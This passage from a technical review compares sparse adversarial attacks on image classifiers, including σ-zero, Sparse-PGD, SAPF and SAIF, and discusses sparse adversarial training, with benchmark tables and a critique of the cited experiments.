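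Now only the smooth count has a gradient. Its slope is 0.004 at 0.8 and 0.031 at 0.4, so after normalisation each step moves the smaller change about eight times as far. The step size is still close to 1 in the second round, so the smaller change jumps from 0.4 past zero to −0.6. With a step size of 0.1, it would fall to 0.3, below the threshold, and become zero. Early rounds can therefore make large, unhelpful moves, which is one reason to save the best perturbation.

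The step size also limits when new entries can join the perturbation. A zero entry can move by at most the step size in one round, so it cannot pass the threshold τ once the step size is smaller than τ. With τ at 0.3 and a step size that falls to zero, this happens after about 63% of the rounds. From then on, the attack can only adjust or drop the nonzero entries it already has, unless repeated failures have lowered τ.

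### Which parts do the work

Cinà and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm one after another and measured the median number of changed entries. Their table labels the two networks C10 and C5, but its results for the full attack match those they report elsewhere for C3 and C4, two CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ1 perturbations.

| Version | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 32 | 20 |
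| Fixed threshold | 32 | 21 |
| No gradient normalisation | 65 | 46 |
| Fixed threshold, no normalisation | 505 | 144 |
| No threshold | 3,070 | 3,068 |

Without the threshold, the attack changes nearly all 3,072 entries, as expected, since tiny changes add little to the penalty. Adjusting the threshold during the run matters a great deal without gradient normalisation, but hardly at all with it.

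Every version in this test keeps the smooth count, so the test does not show how much the smooth count contributes. Without it, the attack would have no gradient after a success, and only the rising threshold could remove changes, though that might still work fairly well.

The value of σ does not seem to matter much on most networks. For σ between 10⁻⁷ and 0.1, the median number of changed entries stayed between 12 and 14 on one robust CIFAR-10 network and between 5 and 7 on one ordinary ImageNet network. The normalisation probably explains part of this. For changes δ well above √σ, the slope is close to 2σ/δ³, so σ scales all the slopes equally and cancels when the attack divides by the largest slope.

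### Medians after 1,000 iterations

The main comparison gives each attack up to 1,000 iterations and lets it change each colour channel separately. The attacks compared include the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image far from the original and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. They also include the Voting Folded Gaussian Attack (VFGA), which adds random noise of one sign to selected entries, building up a set of changed entries that causes an error.

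The table gives median entry counts from Cinà and colleagues. C1 is a CIFAR-10 network trained against dense ℓ∞ perturbations, and C3 is the ℓ1-trained network from Croce and Hein. I1 is an ordinary ResNet-18 for ImageNet, and I4 is an ImageNet transformer trained against ℓ∞ perturbations.

| Attack | C1 | C3 | I1 | I4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 11 | 32 | 5 | 23 |
| Brendel–Bethge, adversarial start | 16 | 34 | 7 | 31 |
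| VFGA | 24 | 51 | 14 | 66 |
| FMN | 26 | 52 | 12 | 58 |
| PDPGD | 63 | 75 | not run | not run |
| EAD | 90 | 800 | 460 | 572 |
| SparseFool | 3,072 | 3,072 | not run | not run |

σ-zero has the lowest median on all four networks, but its lead over Brendel–Bethge varies. It is 31% on C1 and only 6% on C3, where the two attacks fool the network within 50 entries on 73.0% and 72.4% of images. Its lead over FMN is much steadier, at between 38% and 60%.

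How a network is trained matters as much as which of the best attacks is used. σ-zero had to change a median of 5 entries on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 11 on the ℓ∞-trained C1 and 32 on the ℓ1-trained C3. ℓ1 training also helped more than ℓ∞ training in Zhong and Liu's tests with 20 changed pixels. The other ℓ1-trained network, C4, had a median of only 20, partly because it is less accurate. It misclassifies 23.8% of unaltered images, compared with 13.0% for C3, and those images count as zeros in the median.

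The same convention lowers the ImageNet medians. On two further ImageNet networks, every attack had a median of zero, which means that each network misclassified at least half of the 1,000 test images before any attack. Their listed accuracies are 55.6% and 64.0%, so either the sample was unusually hard or the image processing differed.

The attacks differ more clearly in time and memory than in their counts. The table gives seconds per image and peak GPU memory, with batches of 32 images for CIFAR-10 and normally 16 for ImageNet.

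| Attack | C1, time | C1, memory | I1, time | I1, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 0.73 s | 1.5 GB | 1.2 s | 0.8 GB |
| Brendel–Bethge, adversarial start | 4.7 s | 1.6 GB | 232 s | 0.7 GB |
| VFGA | 0.59 s | 11.7 GB | 1.2 s | over 40 GB |
| FMN | 0.59 s | 1.3 GB | 0.73 s | 0.7 GB |

On ImageNet, Brendel–Bethge took nearly 200 times as long as σ-zero. The two attacks use about the same number of passes through the network, so the extra time must come from the optimisation Brendel–Bethge performs in each step. VFGA explores many combinations at once, and on ImageNet it exceeded the graphics card's memory, so Cinà and colleagues had to rerun it with smaller batches.

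With only 100 iterations, σ-zero still succeeded on every image, while FMN's success rate on C1 fell from 100% to 80.7%. The ranking by number of changed entries was less stable. On C3, Brendel–Bethge changed a median of 37 entries in the short run and σ-zero changed 43, although σ-zero was still ten times as fast.

### With a fixed number of changes

Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with attacks that fix the maximum number of changed entries in advance. For this comparison, they stopped σ-zero as soon as it found a successful perturbation within the same limit. With a limit of 100 entries on the ImageNet transformer I4, σ-zero succeeded on 78.8% of images, the better version of Sparse-PGD on 66.3% and Sparse-RS on 45.9%.

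The results were closer on small images. Cinà and colleagues write that σ-zero won in 17 of 18 configurations. But in their main table for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which covers six networks with three budgets each, another attack did better in four of the 18 cases, by at most two percentage points.

Sparse-RS had only 2,000 queries in this test, a fifth of what its designers allowed for untargeted attacks on ImageNet. When Cinà and colleagues gave every attack five times as many steps, Sparse-RS overtook σ-zero on C1 with 24 entries. Its success rate rose from 72.5% to 82.9%, while that of σ-zero rose from 77.1% to 80.9%. On I4, where Sparse-RS reached only 48.8%, the extra queries made little difference.

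### Networks trained against sparse attacks

σ-zero's default settings failed on two CIFAR-10 networks that Zhong and Liu's group had trained to withstand sparse perturbations. Cinà and colleagues include them as C11 and C12. The table gives the median entry counts.

| Attack | C11 | C12 |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero, default settings | 144 | 187 |
| σ-zero, σ = 1 and initial τ = 0.1 | 27 | 22 |
| FMN | 32 | 26 |
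| Brendel–Bethge, adversarial start | 183 | 290 |

With its defaults, σ-zero needed four to seven times as many changes as FMN. It took the lead only after Cinà and colleagues raised σ by a factor of 1,000 and lowered the starting threshold. This weakens the abstract's claim that the attack needs no time-consuming tuning, because a sparse attack is the most relevant test for these networks. An evaluator who ran only the defaults would have greatly overestimated the networks' robustness.

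At σ = 1 the formula no longer resembles a count. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.2 instead of 0.996, and the slopes at 0.4 and 0.8 are almost equal, so small changes no longer shrink faster than large ones. The threshold must then provide most of the sparsity. FMN kept its default settings in this comparison, so its deficit of 15% to 16% may partly reflect the extra tuning that σ-zero received.

### What default settings do to the other attacks

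Cinà and colleagues ran the competing attacks with default settings, taken from the original implementations or from two public libraries. This is reasonable, because tuning every attack on every network would take a lot of computation and leave room for favouritism. But the defaults were chosen for other networks and sometimes for other purposes, so an attack can fail under them for reasons unrelated to its formulation.

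SparseFool's median of 3,072 on C1 looks like such a failure. The attack fooled 18.71% of images within 24 entries, 18.77% within 50, and only 56.4% with no limit. If it were merely less sparse, its success rate would rise gradually with the limit, but it either finished quickly or changed nearly every entry. In the paper's four examples from C1, presented as randomly chosen, SparseFool changed between 3 and 13 entries. Modas and colleagues had reported a median of 25 pixels (at most 75 entries) on a different ℓ∞-trained network.

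The plain Brendel–Bethge attack is also sensitive to its starting point. On C1 it succeeded on 14.7% of images, though the network already misclassified about 10% without any attack. Starting from an adversarial image raised its success rate to 100%. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the plain version succeeded on every image, changing a median of 7 entries.

PDPGD also needed more changes than its designers, Matyasko and Chau, had reported. Its median was 27 entries on the ordinary network, while they reported an average of 3.16 pixels, or at most 9.5 entries, with 10 restarts on a different network. Cinà and colleagues attribute its weakness to a relaxation that does not set the smallest changes to exactly zero. That explanation is doubtful, because the exact proximal steps for both the count and the half-power penalty set values below a threshold to exactly zero.

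σ-zero's lead over FMN and Brendel–Bethge still holds, since both ran properly on most networks and σ-zero consistently beat them at 1,000 iterations. σ-zero also ranked first among the ℓ0 attacks in a separate benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations on nine other robust models, with results close to those of all the attacks combined, although Cinà led that study too. The very large gaps to SparseFool and EAD are weaker evidence of what an ℓ1 formulation can achieve.

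Even σ-zero can miss the minimum. On one of the displayed MNIST images it changed 7 entries, and Sparse-RS needed 4.

### Learning which parts of a dense perturbation to keep

Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, smooth the count in a different place. (This is not the team behind the non-Lipschitz attack.) They first compute a dense perturbation δ with I-FGSM, a standard attack that takes repeated small steps in the direction of the gradient's sign. They then learn a weight wᵢ for each entry:

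minimise J(x + π(w) ⊙ δ) + λ‖π(w)‖₀

Here J falls as the model moves towards a wrong class, and π replaces negative weights with zero. Each positive weight adds 1 to the count through a step function, whose derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump. Lin and colleagues keep the step function but replace its derivative with a narrow bell curve:

(1/(a√π)) · exp(−(w/a)²)

where π is now the usual constant. With their setting of a = 0.1, the slope is 5.6 at a weight of 0, 2.1 at 0.1 and less than 0.001 at 0.3. Unlike σ-zero's surrogate, this one pushes hardest at zero, so it can drive a small weight below the cut-off and remove the entry completely. Once that happens, both the loss and the penalty have a zero gradient for that weight, so the entry has little chance of returning. To remove more entries, they also shift the cut-off upwards.

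A final rule keeps the image valid by scaling each selected change so that its size is at most the smaller of x and 1 − x. A value of 0.9 can move by only 0.1 in either direction, although it could fall by 0.9 and remain valid. A value of exactly 0 or 1 cannot change at all, which rules out changes to most of the black background in an MNIST image.

Lin and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a VGG-16 on ImageNet. The table gives each attack's average counts at a 100% success rate. Lin and colleagues call the counted units pixels, but their percentages show that they counted entries. The targeted attacks aimed for the least likely class.

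| Attack | CIFAR-10, untargeted | ImageNet, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | ImageNet, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 44 | 57 | 69 | 136 |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 | 52 | 424 | 102 | 5,132 |
| SparseFool | 76 | 234 | not run | not run |
| FMN | 106 | 632 | 183 | 1,087 |
| Sparse-RS | 167 | 758 | 244 | 1,293 |

The attack took 4.6 seconds per image on VGG-16, compared with 20.8 for Carlini–Wagner and 519 for the homotopy attack. Its perturbations for VGG-19 also fooled VGG-16, a similar network, on 99.1% of images.

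The comparison does not include σ-zero, and its baselines look weak. SparseFool is ahead of FMN here but was behind it on the CIFAR-10 networks used to test σ-zero. FMN changes an average of 106 entries on CIFAR-10 and 632 on ImageNet, while Cinà and colleagues found medians of 7 and 12 on ordinary networks. The fifty-fold gap on ImageNet suggests that the settings differed too, although the networks were different and an average can be well above a median. In the transfer test, GreedyFool fooled VGG-19 on only 19.2% of images even with direct access to its gradients, although it had succeeded every time in the targeted tests by Zhu and colleagues. The new attack's 44 entries are therefore no evidence that it finds sparser perturbations than σ-zero.

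### Obscuring and leading noise

Lin and colleagues use their perturbations to explain how an image is misclassified. They apply Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that contribute most to a network's score for a class, before and after the attack. In their main example, VGG-16 recognises a candle mainly by its wick, and the attack makes it predict toilet tissue. Some of the changed entries cover the wick, and Lin and colleagues call these "obscuring noise" because they hide features of the true class. Others lie within a shape that resembles a roll of tissue, and these are called "leading noise" because they add features of the new class. In a second example, the attack makes a ResNet-50 classify a canoe as a wing.

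The distinction resembles the one between the two numbers in JSMA's saliency score. Almost any misclassification lowers the true class's score and raises the new one's, so finding both kinds of noise is not surprising. Two examples judged by eye only weakly support the more specific claim that different pixels have these two effects and that people can tell them apart by location. A direct test would restore only the supposed obscuring pixels, then only the leading pixels, and measure how the scores of the two classes change.

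## Sparse-PGD: learning where to change and by how much

The attack by Lin, Lou and colleagues chooses which parts of a fixed dense perturbation to keep. Sparse-PGD, which Zhong and Liu introduced in 2024 and revised in 2025, learns the positions and sizes of the changes together. It is a white-box attack for the budget problem, with at most k changed pixels, and writes the perturbation as

δ = p ⊙ m

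Here p holds a magnitude for every entry, and m is a mask with a 1 at each pixel to change and a 0 elsewhere. All three channels of a pixel share one mask value. Sparse-PGD builds on the earlier attacks PGD0, SAPF and SAIF.

### PGD0: keeping the k largest changes

PGD0, from Croce and Hein, takes a gradient step on every entry, then keeps the changes to the k pixels with the largest gain and restores the others. A pixel's gain is the sum over its channels of s² − (P(s) − s)², the left side of the homotopy attack's rule. This selection gives the valid image within the budget that is nearest to the result of the gradient step.

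Like the projection in FMN-ℓ0, this projection resets the change to zero at every pixel it does not keep. Suppose k = 1, one pixel already has a change of 0.5 and zero gradient, and a second pixel moves by 0.3 per step. The second pixel's change reaches 0.3, which is smaller than 0.5, so the projection resets it to zero. This repeats at every step, so the second pixel never replaces the first, even if changing it by 1 would fool the network. Larger steps can avoid this, but gradients predict the effect of large changes poorly.

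PGD0 needs little computation, and on CIFAR-10 it came close to CornerSearch. It did worse on larger images. With 100 pixels on Restricted ImageNet, it succeeded on 39.3% of images, compared with 49.4% for SparseFool and 64.0% for CornerSearch.

### SAPF and SAIF: separating position from size

Fan, Wu and colleagues, in *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization* (2020), treat the mask as an unknown in an integer programme. Their attack, SAPF, counts entries and solves

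minimise ‖p ⊙ m‖₂² + λL(x + p ⊙ m, t) subject to m containing exactly k ones and otherwise zeros

where L falls as the model moves towards the target class t. To use continuous methods, they replace the requirement that each mᵢ is 0 or 1 with two others: every mᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and the sum of (mᵢ − ½)² equals N/4, where N is the number of entries. No term can exceed ¼, so the sum reaches N/4 only if every mᵢ is 0 or 1. With two entries, (1, 0) gives the required 0.5, but (0.9, 0.1) gives only 0.32.

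SAPF alternates between gradient steps on p and ADMM on m, using a separate copy of the mask for each of the two requirements. Each round takes 2,000 gradient steps for each of p and m, so one attack with ten rounds and up to six values of λ can take 240,000 steps. Fan and colleagues cannot guarantee that the algorithm converges, although it always did in their experiments.

They set k near the number of entries the Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 attack needed to change, so that they could compare the sizes of the changes. On CIFAR-10, SAPF changed 539 entries on average with an ℓ2 norm of 0.44, and Carlini–Wagner changed 603 with a norm of 0.81. However, Carlini and Wagner had reported an average of 13 pixels, or at most 39 entries, on a similar network. The experiment therefore shows that SAPF finds small changes when it is allowed many entries, but not that it can succeed with only a few.

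In *SAIF*, Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022) found that SAPF failed at every budget they tried on ImageNet, from 100 to 5,000 entries. Their attack limits the sum of the mask values to k, lets each value lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and caps the magnitudes. It uses a Frank–Wolfe method to update p and m together. In each round it finds the k entries with the most useful gradients, builds a mask with ones there, and moves the current mask part of the way towards it.

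Moving part of the way from one mask to another keeps the sum within k but can spread the mask over more entries. Halfway between (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which still sums to 2 but changes four entries. The constraint is an ℓ1 limit on the mask and has the same weakness as an ℓ1 limit on the perturbation.

In targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 200 entries and no effective magnitude cap, SAIF succeeded on 84.0% of images, the homotopy attack on 18.2% and GreedyFool on 1.2%. The homotopy results look unreliable. With 100 entries, that attack succeeded on 9.0% of images under a cap of 100/255 but on none without the cap, even though any perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it. It also failed at every budget on ResNet-50.

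### The updates in Sparse-PGD

Sparse-PGD keeps the mask strictly binary, but gives each pixel a continuous score that decides whether it enters the mask. From random starting values, each round does the following:

1. It moves the magnitudes by a fixed step α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips them to the valid range.
2. It moves the scores by a step of length β along their gradient.
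3. It sets the mask to 1 at the k highest scores and 0 elsewhere.
4. It stops if the model misclassifies the image.

Sign steps suit the magnitudes because each entry has its own limits, as in a dense ℓ∞ attack. The default α is 0.25, so an entry can go from black to white in four rounds.

The scores are harder to update because a small change in a score usually leaves the top k unchanged, so the derivative is zero. Sparse-PGD replaces this derivative with the slope of a sigmoid, which maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. To get a pixel's score gradient, it multiplies the loss gradient by the stored magnitude, sums over the channels, and multiplies the result by that slope. The slope is 0.25 at a score of 0 and 0.045 at a score of 3, so extreme scores change slowly.

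A pixel outside the mask also has a score gradient, which estimates the effect of adding that pixel to the mask at its stored magnitude. Its score can therefore build up over several rounds, whereas PGD0 would start again from zero each time.

For example, suppose an image has four pixels and k = 2. The default β is a quarter of the square root of the number of pixels, which is 0.5 here and 8 on CIFAR-10. Suppose also that the score gradient, scaled to length 1, is (−0.1, −0.1, 0.7, 0.7) in two successive rounds.

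| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.50 | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| After one step | 1.15 | 0.75 | 0.65 | −0.15 | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| After two steps | 1.10 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.20 | (1, 0, 1, 0) |

The first step more than doubles the third pixel's score but leaves the mask unchanged. The second step replaces the second pixel in the mask with the third.

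### Two gradients and random restarts

Zhong and Liu use two versions of the gradient to update the magnitudes. The masked version (they call it projected) multiplies the loss gradient by m, so only the k selected pixels move. The unmasked version multiplies it by the sigmoid of the scores. The sigmoid is always positive and the step uses only the gradient's sign, so in practice every pixel moves by α.

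The difference matters for pixels that might be added later. Suppose the third pixel in the example has a stored change of −0.4, but raising that value would increase the loss. The masked version leaves the value at −0.4 and lowers the pixel's score, because adding the pixel with that change is estimated to weaken the attack. The unmasked version moves the stored change to −0.15 and then to 0.1, after which the score starts to rise. Its disadvantage is that it adjusts thousands of magnitudes that have no effect on the current image, using gradients that may be out of date by the time a pixel is added. Zhong and Liu describe the masked gradient as better at exploitation and the unmasked one as better at exploration.

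The mask can still stall, so if it stays the same for three rounds without success, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores and keeps the magnitudes. Zhong and Liu added the parts of Sparse-PGD one at a time in a 20-pixel attack on an ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 network.

| Version | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD0 without restarts | 49.4% |
| Separate magnitudes and mask | 58.0% |
| Adding continuous scores | 33.9% |
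| Adding random restarts | 18.1% |

On its own, splitting the perturbation into two parts weakened the attack. The improvement came from the continuous scores and from trying many masks. The exact values of α and β mattered much less. Multiplying or dividing either one by up to four left accuracy between 18.1% and 21.0%.

### Sparse-AutoAttack and its results

Neither gradient is best on every network, and random search sometimes beats both. Sparse-AutoAttack therefore runs unmasked Sparse-PGD, masked Sparse-PGD and the random search Sparse-RS in turn, each for up to 10,000 iterations. Each attack runs only on the images that survived the previous ones, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all three.

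The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 pixels. The last three networks had sparse adversarial training, the first with PGD0 and the other two with Sparse-PGD. Zhong and Liu call their plain version sAT. Their other version, sTRADES, uses TRADES, a training method that also penalises differences between the predictions for the original and the perturbed image.

| Training | No attack | SAIF | PGD0 | Sparse-RS | Masked Sparse-PGD | Unmasked Sparse-PGD | Sparse-AutoAttack |
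|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.9% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 92.4% | 38.5% | 26.9% | 6.7% | 9.9% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| ℓ2 | 95.2% | 59.6% | 31.8% | 14.9% | 13.5% | 12.0% | 10.2% |
| ℓ1 | 80.7% | 55.6% | 39.8% | 25.0% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 16.9% |
| ℓ0, PGD0 with TRADES | 90.0% | 67.9% | 61.1% | 4.9% | 27.3% | 37.9% | 4.5% |
| ℓ0, sAT | 84.5% | 76.6% | 78.0% | 36.2% | 75.9% | 75.3% | 36.2% |
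| ℓ0, sTRADES | 89.8% | 84.9% | 86.1% | 61.8% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 61.7% |

Sparse-PGD is far stronger than PGD0 and SAIF on the networks with dense or ℓ1 training. Compared with Sparse-RS, it does better on the ℓ2 and ℓ1 networks, somewhat worse on the ℓ∞ network, and about 20 to 40 points worse on the sparse-trained networks.

Training against PGD0 gave mostly false security. The PGD0-trained network in the table kept 61.1% accuracy under PGD0 but only 4.5% under Sparse-AutoAttack, less than the ℓ∞-trained network. Croce and Hein had reported 46.0% accuracy for their own PGD0-trained network against ten-pixel attacks, the strongest of which was CornerSearch. Zhong and Liu trained a network with the same PGD0 settings, and it kept 20.7% accuracy under CornerSearch and 15.1% under Sparse-AutoAttack.

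The ranking of the training methods is similar at smaller budgets. Zhong and Liu trained the sparse networks separately for each budget. The ranges cover several networks.

| Training | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞, four networks | 22.6–25.0% | 11.3–13.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
| ℓ2, four networks | 30.6–43.8% | 13.8–25.5% | 4.9–14.1% |
| ℓ1, two networks | 43.2–45.9% | 28.0–29.0% | 16.8–16.9% |
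| ℓ0 with PGD0, two networks | 13.9–15.1% | 5.6–7.1% | 2.4–4.5% |
| ℓ0, sAT | 57.4% | 37.6% | 36.2% |
| ℓ0, sTRADES | 71.6% | 63.7% | 61.7% |

### Why Sparse-PGD fails on networks trained against it

On the sAT and sTRADES networks, Sparse-AutoAttack gives almost the same robust accuracy as Sparse-RS alone. Adding both versions of Sparse-PGD lowers the accuracy of sTRADES by 0.1 points, and the full ensemble takes 148 minutes for 1,000 images, compared with 59 for Sparse-RS. Zhong and Liu note that Sparse-RS was still improving after 10,000 iterations. The 61.7% is therefore an upper limit that depends on one unfinished search, and the true robust accuracy may be noticeably lower.

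Zhong and Liu attribute the failure to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead an attack although adversarial examples exist. Measurements in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* support this. The correlation between the predicted and actual effect of adding a pixel was −0.29 on sAT and −0.13 on sTRADES, so the pixels that looked most promising tended to be worse than average. The gradients can still help an attack, since σ-zero did well on two sparse-trained networks after retuning.

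The paper identifies the rule for accepting changes as the main fault. Sparse-PGD moves to every new mask, even if the loss doesn't improve, while Sparse-RS keeps only improvements. In a simple model, 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, the attack can change 20, and it succeeds once ten of those 20 are helpful. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. An attack that swaps one pixel at random and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

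The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search, combines the two approaches. It uses the gradient to suggest which pixels to swap and the gradient's sign to choose their colours, but keeps a swap only if the loss improves. Without that last rule, the share of images the attack failed to break rose by 9 to 29 percentage points. On 17 of 18 combinations of network and budget, the attack was stronger than Sparse-AutoAttack or within one point of it, and on eight it was significantly stronger. It uses the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image, while Sparse-AutoAttack can use 70,000.

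### Training networks against Sparse-PGD

An attack used for adversarial training has to work within a few steps. Sparse-RS does poorly with fewer than about 1,000 iterations, and Zhong and Liu found that training with 20 steps of it gave trivial robustness. Sparse-PGD is much stronger in short runs, so they train with 20 steps of it instead and stop early on images the network already misclassifies.

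Sparse-PGD is changed in three ways for training. Each batch uses the masked or unmasked gradient at random, the scores restart only after ten unchanged rounds, and the attacker may change 120 pixels instead of the 20 allowed in the test. All three choices had large effects on the robust accuracy of sTRADES, which was 61.7% with all of them in place. Accuracy fell to 41.5% with only the masked gradient and 39.4% with only the unmasked one. Restarting after three rounds gave 51.7%. Training with 20 pixels gave 34.0%, and training with 200 gave 55.5%.

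The gain is large even if the 61.7% is too optimistic, since the best ℓ1-trained network kept only 16.9%. sTRADES lost about 4 points of clean accuracy and sAT about 9, compared with a standard network of slightly different design. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, sAT kept 61.2% accuracy against 200 changed pixels, and its clean accuracy was 86.2%, higher than the standard network's 83.0%. On a traffic-sign dataset, sAT kept 85.4% against 600 changed pixels, while the standard network kept 0.3%.

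Robustness to changes in scattered pixels carries over only partly to patches of connected pixels. Zhong and Liu extended Sparse-PGD to patches by scoring patch positions instead of single pixels. One 5 × 5 patch reduced the accuracy of sTRADES to 26.7%, compared with 55.9% for a network they trained against such patches and 1.7% for a standard network.

The main cost is time. On one graphics card, sTRADES took five and a half hours on CIFAR-10 and 359 hours on ImageNet-100.

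### Why single-step training fails

Using one attack step instead of 20 would remove most of that computation. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tried this in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*. Robust accuracy against 20-pixel attacks fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

The sAT failure is a case of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but not stronger ones. One such network classified 77.5% of unaltered images and 90.4% of those with single-step perturbations correctly, but Sparse-AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero. In training against dense perturbations, the usual cause is perturbations of the wrong size. Here, accuracy stayed at 69% or more when the single-step perturbations were scaled down to between 10% and 80% of their size. Zhong and colleagues conclude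 that the single-step attack picks the wrong pixels, so existing remedies that adjust the size of the changes do not solve the problem.

A second difficulty is that the training loss is unusually rough. A tiny change in the network's weights can make a completely different set of pixels the most harmful, which makes the gradient used to update the weights jump. Zhong and colleagues prove a bound on this jump that grows with the distance between the two worst-case perturbations. With the usual training budgets on CIFAR-10, two sparse perturbations can be up to 26.8 apart in ℓ2 distance, compared with about 6.9 for ℓ1 training, 3.5 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ2. They also measured sharper curvature in sparse training, even with a budget of one pixel.

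The evidence that roughness worsens the overfitting is mostly correlational. In one test, 20-step sAT without early stopping also overfitted, and its training gradients were larger than with early stopping.

### Smoothing the loss

Zhong and colleagues smooth the loss in two ways. Soft labels replace the single correct class with probabilities spread across classes. These probabilities are either a running average of the network's past predictions or, in TRADES, its prediction for the unaltered image. A trade-off loss mixes the losses on unaltered and perturbed images, which gives less weight to jumps in the loss on perturbed images. They prove that soft labels lower the bound on how fast the loss can change, and that the trade-off loss lowers the bound on jumps in the loss gradient.

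They also add random noise to the training images. The table gives robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack after single-step training.

| Loss | No additions | Noise | Running-average labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 0.0% | 0.3% | 29.3% | 43.8% |
| Trade-off loss | 2.6% | 17.5% | 30.3% | 39.2% |
| sTRADES | 31.0% | 46.9% | 61.4% | 63.0% |

Either kind of soft label prevents the collapse, but the trade-off loss alone has little effect. sTRADES already includes soft labels and a trade-off loss, which explains why its single-step version lost accuracy without failing completely.

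The best combination takes 50 minutes on CIFAR-10. The next table compares it with 20-step training, with and without the same additions.

| Training | Time | No attack | Masked Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-step sTRADES | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 84.6% | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| 20-step sTRADES, both additions | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 74.1% | 66.1% | 65.5% |
| Single-step sTRADES, both additions | 50 min | 82.5% | 67.2% | 65.4% | 63.0% |

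Single-step training scores 2.5 points below the best 20-step result and takes less than a sixth of the time. Its robust accuracy is slightly higher than that of the original sTRADES, but its clean accuracy is 7 points lower. The 20-step version with the same additions has the same drop in clean accuracy. On ImageNet-100, single-step training cut the training time from 359 hours to 44.

The smoother training also narrows the gap between the gradient attack, masked Sparse-PGD, and the random search, Sparse-RS, from 23 points on the original sTRADES network to less than 2 on the single-step network. The single-step network's robust accuracy is therefore less likely to be an artefact of misleading gradients.

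## How the attacks are related and which finds the fewest changes

The eight attacks use different formulations and algorithms, but most choose their first positions by the size of the gradient. They differ more in whether they can revise that choice and in how they reduce small changes to exactly zero.

### The first step selects by gradient size

The homotopy attack penalises the exact count, yet its first step works much like a saliency attack. Start from a zero perturbation and ignore the limits on pixel values. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss at entry i and 1/L is the step size, the gradient step gives s = −gᵢ/L. The hard-thresholding rule keeps the entry if s² > 2λ/L. Substituting for s and multiplying both sides by L² gives gᵢ² > 2λL, or

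|gᵢ| > √(2λL)

The first step therefore keeps exactly the entries whose gradients exceed a fixed threshold in magnitude, and λ determines how many it keeps. With L = 1 and λ = 0.02, the threshold is 0.2, so gradients of (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) produce the perturbation (−0.5, 0.3, 0).

The attacks differ in the next step. Suppose the gradient at the new image is (−0.4, 0, 0.3). The gradient step then gives (−0.1, 0.3, −0.3). The first entry's magnitude is now below 0.2, so it returns to zero, whereas JSMA would have kept it permanently. The third entry enters the support.

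Other sparse attacks have similar rules for a first step from zero:

| Method | Entries that become nonzero |
|---|---|
| ℓ1 penalty | Gradient size above λ |
| Half-power penalty | Gradient size above 1.5·λ^(2/3)·L^(1/3) |
| ℓ0 penalty | Gradient size above √(2λL) |
| Projection onto k entries | The k largest gradients |
| σ-zero, default settings | Gradient size at least 30% of the largest |

All five rules rank the entries identically, so replacing the ℓ1 norm with an ℓp penalty or the exact count does not help an attack pick better positions at the start. It changes how many entries become nonzero, how large their changes are, and how easily they return to zero. If the first gradients are misleading, all these methods start from the same poor ranking. Limits on pixel values can alter the ranking, however, because the exact proximal step for the count also depends on how far each entry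 can move.

SparseFool also ranks entries by gradient, but computes the gradient near the decision boundary instead of at the original image. Sparse-PGD starts from random scores, so its first mask doesn't depend on the gradient.

The one-pixel attack is the budget problem with k = 1, solved without gradients. A CIFAR-10 image then has only 1,024 possible supports, so the combinatorial difficulty disappears and the remaining task is to find a colour that works. The smallest k at which a perfect budget attack succeeds also solves the minimum-count problem. A binary search over k would find it in about ten runs on a CIFAR-10 image, though a real budget attack may fail even when k is large enough.

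### A scaled ℓ1 norm fits the count better

SparseFool's ℓ1 norm treats a change of 0.1 the same at every entry, even if one entry can change by at most 0.1 and another by up to 1. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) show that the tightest convex approximation to the set of perturbations with at most k changes takes these limits into account. This approximation is the set's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. The hull is the part of a scaled, ℓ1-like region that lies within the limits on pixel values.

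For a greyscale image, let rᵢ be the furthest that entry i can move in the direction of its change. A perturbation within the pixel limits belongs to the convex hull if

sum of |δᵢ|/rᵢ ≤ k

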